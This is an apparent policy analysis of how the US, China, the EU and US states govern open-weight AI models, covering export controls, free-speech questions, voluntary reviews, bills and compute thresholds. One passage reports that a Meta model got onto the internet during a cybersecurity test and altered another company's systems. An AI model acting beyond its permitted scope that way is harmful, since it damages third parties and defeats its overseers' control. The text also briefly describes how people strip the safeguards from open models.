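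The exclusion made little difference at the time. Meta's largest open model, Llama 3.1, had 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens of text. Training compute is roughly six times the product of those two numbers, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is less than two fifths of the threshold. But the department also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, even above the threshold, because there was no point in controlling a model when a better one was freely available. A single company could therefore have shrunk the set of controlled closed models by releasing an open model stronger than any before it.

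In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. China's draft is now stricter on paper, because it would at least require developers to report open releases above the thresholds.

### The June shutdown

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Michael Aaron Cody in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026). The administration lifted the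 controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

The directive's legal basis was doubtful. Anthropic's customers received only the models' answers, not the weights, and the department's older guidance had advised that letting foreigners use software on a remote server did not count as exporting it. China's commerce ministry takes the same view in its draft catalogue. But Anthropic complied, and the government withdrew the directive before any court ruled on it.

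The episode shows that Washington can stop a hosted American model as abruptly as Beijing stopped Ant's share sale. Washington used a letter from the commerce secretary and needed no new statute. Chinese negotiators could fairly cite the episode if American officials said they had no power over their own frontier developers.

The June directive shows much less about open weights. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights in May, the directive would have been useless, because users would have been running their own copies and the weights would have fallen under the exclusion for published technology. A similar letter sent before publication might work, at least on a large company with other business before the government. But the company could reply that posting the weights would take them outside the regulations, and it is not clear who would win. Cody adds that the June restriction was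 hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere.

### Are weights speech?

If the government required a licence to publish weights, some developer would almost certainly sue. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that require people to get official permission before they speak.

The usual precedent is *Bernstein v. United States*. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, as though he were exporting weapons, and he sued in 1995. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to each other, so the licensing scheme was a prior restraint. It found the restraint unlawful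 because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal before a judge.

*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then loosened its encryption rules, and the full court never ruled on the case. The panel had also stressed that it was not treating all software as expressive.

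Weights are harder to defend as speech than Snuffle. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they work mainly as instructions for a machine, whereas people use source code to communicate. A programmer can learn how Bernstein's method works by reading his code, but nobody can learn much by reading 100 billion numbers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the legal risks of licensing AI models, also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even the policy writer Dean Ball, who wants lawyers to bring free-speech cases on behalf of AI, has urged them to get past "'code is speech' copium" in a post quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

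People who argue that the First Amendment protects weights usually start from what a model produces. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on two lines of Supreme Court cases. The first establishes that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. The second, which includes *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), protects editorial choices, and Barthold argues that these include a developer's choice of training data, objectives and guardrails. If courts accepted that argument, developers could challenge some limits on training as well as limits on release. An essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, goes further and claims that language models are themselves a form of "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

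Salib, a law professor, takes a middle position. He denies that a model's output is protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating through it. But he accepts that the First Amendment applies, less strictly, when the government regulates the tools people use to speak and listen, such as loudspeakers. Courts seem most likely to adopt this view. Rozenshtein's argument is convincing about the file itself, but a ban on the file also limits what its users can write and read with it.

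A federal appeals court took a similar middle course in 2001, after film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* for posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was partly speech, but upheld an order to take it down because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Under that approach, a licence that depended on a model's measured ability to break into computers would have a reasonable chance of surviving in court, while one that depended on the model's political answers, as China's chatbot filing partly does, would have almost no chance.

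In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) regards the question as unsettled but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme. The Supreme Court set out these protections in cases on film censorship. Officials must decide within a short fixed period, a court must be able to review a refusal promptly, and the government must prove its case. These requirements would slow a regulator down. A few weeks' delay before publication does no harm to a restraint commitment, but a rule that lets a developer publish when the deadline passes would harm it.

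A treaty would not free Washington from constitutional limits, as the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Under international law, however, a state generally can't use its own constitution to excuse breaking a treaty. If Washington guaranteed that no American would publish certain weights and a court then struck down the licensing law, the United States would be in breach with no lawful way to comply. Signing an obligation of conduct would be much safer.

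The law also limits informal pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress speech. If weights counted as speech, an American official who pressured a developer the way Chinese regulators do when they summon an executive could be sued.

### The federal review

President Trump created a review of frontier models by executive order on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not mention open weights. It directs officials to develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the head of the National Security Agency to decide when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it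 to other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners.

All of this is voluntary. Section 3(c) of the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. In the order, Trump therefore disclaimed any compulsory control over two of the three acts, training and release. He was tougher on use, since Section 4 tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under laws that already apply whether the model is open, closed or modified. That is the "guardrail" Trump meant in his September post about the Department of Justice.

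The exemption for open weights came two months later, in the framework that officials wrote to carry out the order and discussed with company executives at the White House on 4 August. People familiar with the framework told the Wall Street Journal that only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would be asked to submit them (Ramkumar, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, 2026). The likely candidates were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026).

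Outsiders cannot check the framework's wording. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), and still had not done so on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026). A coalition from the left and right called for its release. Officials had shown the framework to large companies but largely left out open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), so a startup could not easily find out whether it was exempt. It is also unclear whether the exemption covers foreign models. Ramkumar's sources spoke of models made by American companies, while MacCarthy thinks Chinese open models escape review as well.

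MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association. They were fighting a different proposal, a suggestion by some officials to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. MacCarthy thinks the campaign was right to oppose a ban but "overshot its mark" when open models were also exempted from safety review.

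His best example is Meta. During a cybersecurity test, Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, four weeks after it began selling access to the model. If Meta publishes the next version's weights, that alone could let the model avoid the review, even though Meta could not reverse the release.

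A common defence of the exemption is that testing an open model is pointless, since users can strip out its safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning or distilling them. That answer is weak, because the developer of a closed model can cut off a customer who tries. A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards already removed. OpenAI did something like this before it released gpt-oss, by training the larger model to be as dangerous as its researchers could make it in biology and hacking. They judged that even this version fell short of the company's own threshold for high risk. A government reviewer could ask for the same test, which would be most useful before release.

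The review is voluntary but has some force. Ramkumar reports that OpenAI delayed its latest tools while officials finished the framework, and MacCarthy calls the scheme "voluntary in name only" because of the threat of export controls. That could give a Chinese negotiator some reassurance about closed American models, but none about open ones.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the two-page document asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

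- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord created no new legal duties, though its signatories accepted that turning its measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 3 December that the six companies had followed up by agreeing to form internal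 safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

Five of the six signatories, all but Anthropic, have published weights. The Accord therefore includes the largest American companies that release models, but its controls suit closed models better. A developer can monitor a model in deployment only if it runs the model itself. The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Meta could try to do this for copies on its own servers, but not for copies on other people's. Internal monitoring and an outside audit could still catch a dangerous model before the company published it, but the Accord does not oblige the company to hold such a model back.

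The startups that publish weights did not sign, and neither did any university. Microsoft and Amazon, whose clouds host many open models, did not sign either. The six signatories made their commitments to the president and to each other, so if one of them abandoned its commitments, China would have no grounds for complaint under any agreement.

### Bills in Congress

Three proposals before Congress in early December 2026 would give Washington more control. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law.

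The three proposals would affect open release at different moments. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. It is the only one of the three that makes the developer wait by default. Applied to weights, its approval requirement is the licence to publish that the *Bernstein* panel would have examined most sceptically. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. If officials could block models but developers did not generally need approval, officials would have to learn of a dangerous model and act before the upload.

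The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine models before release. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Developers of open-weight models would be liable for software they could no longer correct, unless Congress or the courts shifted responsibility to whoever runs or modifies it. That could discourage open release more than any licence. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. State laws, which already require safety plans from the largest developers, would remain in force under all three proposals.

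### The case against early restrictions

Restricting open weights is politically difficult because opposition extends well beyond the companies that depend on them. On 24 July 2026, thirty-two companies and industry groups published a joint statement, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, asking policymakers to support open models and avoid premature restrictions. The signatories listed in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) include Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla, Palantir and the startup investor Y Combinator.

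They argued that open weights increase competition, lower costs and let organisations keep control of their own data. They conceded that the risks are "real and distinct", since a developer loses control of published weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But they wrote that as attackers use more advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. They added that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outside researchers can find and fix more flaws when they can examine the weights.

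Hugging Face's experience in July, when it fell back on a Chinese open-weight model, supports the point about defenders. The best reply is that defenders can get strong models without everyone getting them. Trump's executive order already provides for trusted partners to receive covered models early, and a company could give hospitals and software maintainers similar access. But small organisations that nobody thinks to list would probably miss out, and Hugging Face already had access to the models whose safeguards got in its way.

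A second argument, made in an August 2026 essay in Just Security, a law and policy journal, is that shutting down American open-weight development would push the world's users towards Chinese models without slowing Chinese progress. This is a strong objection to restraint by the United States alone, but it would be much weaker if Beijing accepted the same limit. American companies would still want to see Chinese developers comply before they gave up any business.

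### Buying restraint, or controlling the hosts

Because compulsion is legally risky, some proposals would have Washington offer developers incentives instead. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, builds on a request by the leading laboratories for an antitrust safe harbour. This would let them cooperate against theft and distillation of their models, which competition law might otherwise treat as collusion. The brief would grant the safe harbour to laboratories that agree to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

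The evaluation would give Washington a say over release without a licensing law, because companies would accept it voluntarily. But the bargain also obliges them to publish, so a company behind schedule would want its model to pass, as would customers who had planned around the release. A model that passed could still become dangerous a year later if someone built a better harness for it, and the developer could not withdraw it. Startups with nothing to gain from antitrust protection would remain outside the arrangement.

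Hedlin would instead have the government publish standards for performance and safety, and promise to pay American laboratories that deliver frontier open-weight models meeting them. He estimates the cost at tens of billions of dollars. A condition attached to a payment is easier to defend in court than a ban. Some startups that publish weights have had trouble raising capital, so the offer should attract them. But the program would also pay for models that a restraint commitment might later forbid, and give more companies a reason to oppose that commitment. Hedlin would answer that only a country with such models can bargain over them. He is probably right about diplomacy, but paying for the models would make the eventual promise harder to keep at home.

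The remaining approach is to regulate other companies, since developers lose control of their weights once they publish them. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. MacCarthy suggests regulating the sites where people download weights, such as Hugging Face, and the cloud companies whose servers many people use to run them. These companies are easily subject to American law, and banning them from hosting a model that had failed its safety review would keep most ordinary businesses from using it.

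Some critics would abandon export controls. An essay in Just Security argues that controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also calls for dropping export controls, though it agrees with MacCarthy that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act.

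The harder objection is that determined people don't need an American host. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, a large language model. Within about a week someone had posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets users copy files directly from each other's computers. Meta asked hosting sites to remove copies, but the weights stayed in circulation. Control over American hosts would have limited LLaMA's use by companies wary of legal risk, but done little to stop anyone who already had the torrent.

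## Which developers do the frontier AI laws leave out?

Current laws on frontier AI leave out most of the developers that publish weights. Congress has not passed a law on advanced models, but California, New York and Illinois have. All three states reserve their main duties for companies that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and take in more than $500 million a year. The European Union's rules start at 10^25 FLOP and have no revenue test. An efficient developer can make a strong model below both compute thresholds.

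### The coverage tests

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025, and has applied since January 2026. New York then rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to resemble it. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 starts at the same time, though its safety-plan and audit duties wait until 2028. These are the three states' tests, alongside those of the EU's AI Act and China's draft export catalogue:

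| Law | Compute test | Revenue test | Open weights | Universities | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | More than $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | No exemption | No exemption | Any size: short report at release; incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: published safety plan; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
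| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | No exemption | Exempts academic research at accredited New York institutions, and the Empire AI consortium | Similar to California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also register and share the regulator's costs |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | No exemption | No exemption | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers |
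| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, for a presumption of systemic risk | None | Exempt from some basic duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk | Excludes models made solely for scientific research | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| China, draft catalogue | 10^26 FLOP, or 2 trillion weights, or a top-ten ranking | None | Automatic export licence | Published papers fall outside the controls | Export licence |

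The state laws define two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains or starts to train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The wording is nearly identical in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and AGORA's copy of the California statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

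All three laws define deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly covers posting its weights. But some of the duties suit closed models better. For example, a large developer's safety plan has to explain how the company protects its unreleased weights, and that protection serves no purpose once the weights are public.

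European Commission guidelines treat a model that generates text, speech, images or video as "general-purpose" once its training passes 10^23 FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Under Article 51, the Commission can also classify a model trained with less compute the same way if it judges the capabilities or impact equivalent (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

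### Four developers

An American lab with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP falls under all three state laws. It must publish a safety plan and follow it. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just passes the revenue test. New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing or deploying a frontier model in the state until they file a disclosure statement, but the statement covers the company's owners, offices and contacts. None of the three laws lets officials stop a training run or a release because the model is dangerous.

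A startup can reach 10^26 operations with hardly any revenue. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that renting the chips for this would cost about $70 million, on an optimistic assumption about prices. AI startups can raise far more than $70 million from investors, and the revenue test does not count investment. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in 2025 before it had a product on sale.

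Under SB 53, such a startup would not have to write a safety plan or publish an assessment of the model's dangers. It would have to publish a short report with its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It would also have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it ignored these duties, the attorney general could not seek a civil penalty, because the penalty clauses in all three states name only large frontier developers. In California, employees could still sue the startup if it punished them for raising an alarm. If the startup offered the model in the EU, the EU's full set of duties would apply to it.

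DeepSeek falls outside the state laws because its models take less than 10^26 FLOP to train, the threshold those laws set. V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses between 50 and 90 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, it took between 0.9 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to the EU's threshold but less than a fifth of the states'. Heavy reinforcement learning after the main run would add to that total, but would have to multiply it several times over to reach 10^26.

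DeepSeek's compute matters more than its nationality, because the RAISE Act applies to any frontier model deployed or operated even partly in New York, wherever the developer is based. DeepSeek's revenue matters only if one of its models passes the compute test, and then the income of affiliates such as the hedge fund High-Flyer would count too. The ranking test in China's draft does cover V4-Pro, but the draft exempts weights that are already public.

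The laws leave out American startups in the same way. Arcee AI's Trinity Large has 400 billion weights, uses 13 billion of them at a time and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Arcee has no obligations under any of the three state laws.

A university group is usually even further from the compute thresholds. With a thousand chips, at the speed assumed in the earlier examples, it would need about 290 days to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP and nearly eight years to reach the states' 10^26. New York's exemption for academic research therefore changes very little at present. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California has no equivalent. A rich private university in California that passed the compute test could count as a *large* frontier developer, because the definition doesn't limit gross revenues to sales. A public university in Illinois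 might fall outside that state's law, which defines a developer as a "person" and ends its list of what counts as a person with "any other nongovernmental organization".

### Why legislators exempt small developers

The California legislature explained in the statute that it wanted to track the most advanced AI "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A safety plan and regular risk assessments require specialists, whom a company of twenty people may not have. In New York and Illinois, covered developers also pay for the regulator. The more of its budget a startup has to spend on compliance, the more reason its founders have to start it elsewhere or not at all.

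Bargaining widened the exemptions. SB 53's supporters answered opponents by raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropping independent audits and excluding models below the compute threshold, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York's original bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered models distilled from those if the distillation cost more than $5 million, but the final law has no distillation clause. Illinois's law requires independent audits, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the California and New York laws do not.

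The exemption for low compute is easier to defend than the one for low revenue. Most small models are weak, and a regulator that had to read reports on all of them would have little time for the few that could be dangerous. But a startup with little revenue that can spend $70 million on one training run can also afford to assess the resulting model. Revenue measures how well a company sells its models, and a laboratory with no customers may have a more dangerous model than one with millions of customers.

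The California legislature seems to have known that the exemptions might not last. In another of SB 53's findings, it warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to vote on any change.

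### How many models cross the thresholds

Lawmakers chose 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP when few or no models had reached them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model Epoch estimated at more than 10^26. Epoch expected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. It expected more than 200 by the start of 2030. Others who extrapolated the trends to the end of 2028 reached median estimates of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 (90% range 45 to 148).

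Actual counts are harder to come by because many developers do not disclose their training compute. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and the one for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. DeepSeek is not on the list. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26. The number of models above 10^26 by December 2026 is almost certainly higher than these known cases, because laboratories have bought far more chips since mid-2025.

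Outsiders can estimate a model's compute from its test scores, but with large errors. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek's V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. The method overestimates how much compute an efficient developer has used, so a foreign government relying on test scores could accuse that developer of crossing a threshold it had stayed well below.

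As more models pass a fixed threshold, it stops distinguishing frontier models from the rest. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models might pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it despite requests from governments and experts (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, but the AI Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically. It cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

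A legislator could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 models a year would have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute by 2030, which would keep the regulator's workload small. But a trailing developer could then publish, without any duty, a model as capable as one that had required close supervision a year or two earlier. That model would be just as dangerous as before, unless people had since learned to defend against it.

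### What training compute leaves out

Heim and Koessler make the best case for compute thresholds. A cloud company can check how much compute a training run uses without seeing the training data or the model's design. Because compute costs money, a threshold also spares academics and small businesses without a separate exemption.

They recommend the threshold only as a first filter, because compute is an imprecise measure of risk. More compute lowers the model's error in predicting text, lower error tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. None of these relations is exact, so the inaccuracies accumulate. They propose that crossing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and that the test results should decide which safeguards the developer needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns against using compute alone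 for high-stakes decisions.

A filter of this kind fails when a dangerous model falls below its threshold, because nobody then runs the tests. This can happen as training methods improve, since a threshold that once excluded only weak models gradually excludes strong ones. Heim and Koessler accept this as a reason to lower thresholds over time, but they also give reasons to raise them. Chips get cheaper, so more small developers cross any fixed threshold, and experience may show that models just above it are harmless. Deciding whether to raise or lower a threshold requires testing models on both sides of it, and the state laws require no testing below it.

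Work after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, also matters more than it did. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. Later stages such as fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, although they could improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five to twenty would. That advice dates from May 2024, just before developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. By July 2025, xAI's charts for Grok 4 showed about as much compute going into reinforcement learning as into pre-training. This makes the decisions by California and the EU to count both look better. Counting both still misses methods that greatly improve a model while adding only 1% to its compute, because they barely change the total.

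Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions. A user can run a model a hundred times on one problem and keep the best answer, or let it reason for hours. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an illustrative case in which a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training for a single quick answer needs only 10^24 if the model uses much more compute to answer. Among laws with compute thresholds, it found none that attached a duty to compute used for answering. Repeated attempts help most where a computer can check the results, as in hacking, where it can check whether an attack on a test machine worked.

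The developer of a closed model could cap how long a customer runs it, but users of an open-weight model decide that themselves, and the developer may not know who they are. The cost of running the model offers some protection, because someone who wants thousands of attempts has to pay for chip time on each one, whereas a more heavily trained model might succeed on the first. This cost limits hobbyists more than it limits a well-funded criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.

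Distillation widens the gap, because the developer of the new model did not pay to train the one it copies. If a startup collects 10 billion tokens of answers from a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time, producing those answers takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, at two operations per weight per token. The AI Act's recitals would count the compute used to generate synthetic training data toward a model's total, but this amount is only a five-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

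Heim and Koessler partly answer this by pointing out that a developer using a given method gets a worse model if it cuts training compute, so it can't easily avoid the rule and stay at the frontier. That is true of developers trying to evade the law, but DeepSeek and Arcee didn't need to, since the methods and chips available to them put their models below 10^26 FLOP anyway. The thresholds are reasonably good for identifying the companies that spend most, but poor for identifying every model that could do serious harm.

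### Promising beyond the reach of the law

Based on existing American law, Washington could assure Beijing that the largest developers in three states will soon have to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, but not that any of them will refrain from training or releasing a model. Nor could it guarantee that the disclosures will continue, since state officials enforce these laws and state legislatures can repeal them.

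Proposals for an international agreement would cover much smaller training runs than the frontier laws do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name compute thresholds. Two of the four would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require licences or monitoring from 10^25. Another would ban it above 10^25. The strictest would ban it above 10^24 and regulate it from 10^22. Sixteen H100 chips could do 10^22 operations in under three weeks, so the strictest proposal would cover many university groups. Its ban would have forbidden both DeepSeek's V3 and Arcee's Trinity Large. A government that signed any of these agreements would need a new domestic law, because the thresholds in the state laws are too high for everything except the bans at 10^27.

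A new law could bind small developers without giving them all the duties of a large laboratory. The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban covers everyone, and size decides only who must make declarations and admit inspectors. The frontier AI laws instead use a threshold to decide who has any duty at all. A restraint commitment could follow the convention by forbidding anyone to publish a model that fails a defined test of dangerous capability, while requiring only developers above a compute threshold to report their work in advance.

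Developers the laws leave out would need a cheap way to find out whether their model was dangerous before releasing it, perhaps a free test from a public institute. California lets a developer publish its transparency report when it releases the model, which is early enough to inform customers but too late for an official who might want to stop an open release. The EU's power to designate models below its threshold has a similar weakness, because the Commission may not learn how capable an open-weight model is until the public does.

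Without such a law, Washington could make a narrower promise that covered only developers who meet the compute and revenue tests, and state openly that everyone else was excluded. Beijing would then know what the promise covered, which would be very little for open-weight models. A promise on behalf of "American developers" would sound better, but it would make Washington answerable for startups that have no obligations to its regulators and don't even have to notify them after training a model.

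## Do universities and state research institutes need a promise of their own?

Most universities do not need a promise of their own. They own too few chips to train a frontier model, and a general ban on releasing dangerous models would cover them anyway. The case is stronger for state-backed laboratories. At least one in China may have enough chips to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws and in China's draft catalogue, and the American government has announced a computer of that class for a laboratory it owns. A promise about such laboratories concerns the government's own conduct, so the government could not blame a breach on a private developer who evaded its controls.

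### What they train, and on how many chips

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published Intern-S1-Pro, a model for scientific work, on 4 February 2026. The model has a trillion weights, divided into 512 groups called "experts". It uses eight experts at a time, or about 22 billion weights, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). The laboratory's paper, *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), describes more than 100 specialised tasks in fields such as chemistry and the life sciences. The team trained an existing model on another 6 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of 10^26.

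The laboratory could probably do much more. LabIndex's *PJLab*, an online profile, estimates that the laboratory has over 30,000 AI chips. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, that many chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 97 days. The estimate is unconfirmed, Chinese-made chips are often slower, and a research laboratory rarely gives its whole cluster to one project. Even so, the laboratory is far closer to the threshold than an ordinary university.

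In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion weights that it had built with researchers from Tsinghua University. Since then the largest Chinese training runs have moved into companies, some of which have ties to Tsinghua. Zhipu (now Z.ai) grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory in 2019, and in 2022 it supplied the chips the university used to train its GLM-130B model. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua. A promise that covered only academic institutions would stop applying to a team as soon as it left to form a company.

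Most Chinese institutions buy on a much smaller scale. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a contract for four Nvidia A100s at a state institute under the industry ministry, and a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten gaming cards for remote control of a container terminal. These single purchases do not show what either institution already owned, but the equipment listed is far too little to train a frontier model.

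The most ambitious academic developer in the United States is Ai2, a nonprofit institute in Seattle that publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. It trained Olmo 3, a model with 32 billion weights, in about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, using a little over 10^24 FLOP. For comparison, Sam Altman said in July 2025 that OpenAI would have well over a million chips running by the end of that year.

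The federal government has tried to narrow the gap. In January 2024, the National Science Foundation (NSF) started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics time on federal supercomputers and on machines lent by companies. The NSF also paid for Horizon, a supercomputer at the University of Texas designed with about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Together, the NSF and Nvidia gave Ai2 $152 million, part of which paid for a new cluster that Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announced in May. The NSF concedes that powerful models now cost more than university laboratories and federally funded researchers can afford.

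The exception is the Department of Energy. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory. A developer would need about that many chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in a month. A contractor runs Argonne, but the government owns the laboratory and decides what its computers are used for. The government could guarantee that nobody would use Solstice to train a model above an agreed limit, without passing a new law or raising any question of free speech.

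### What Beijing controls

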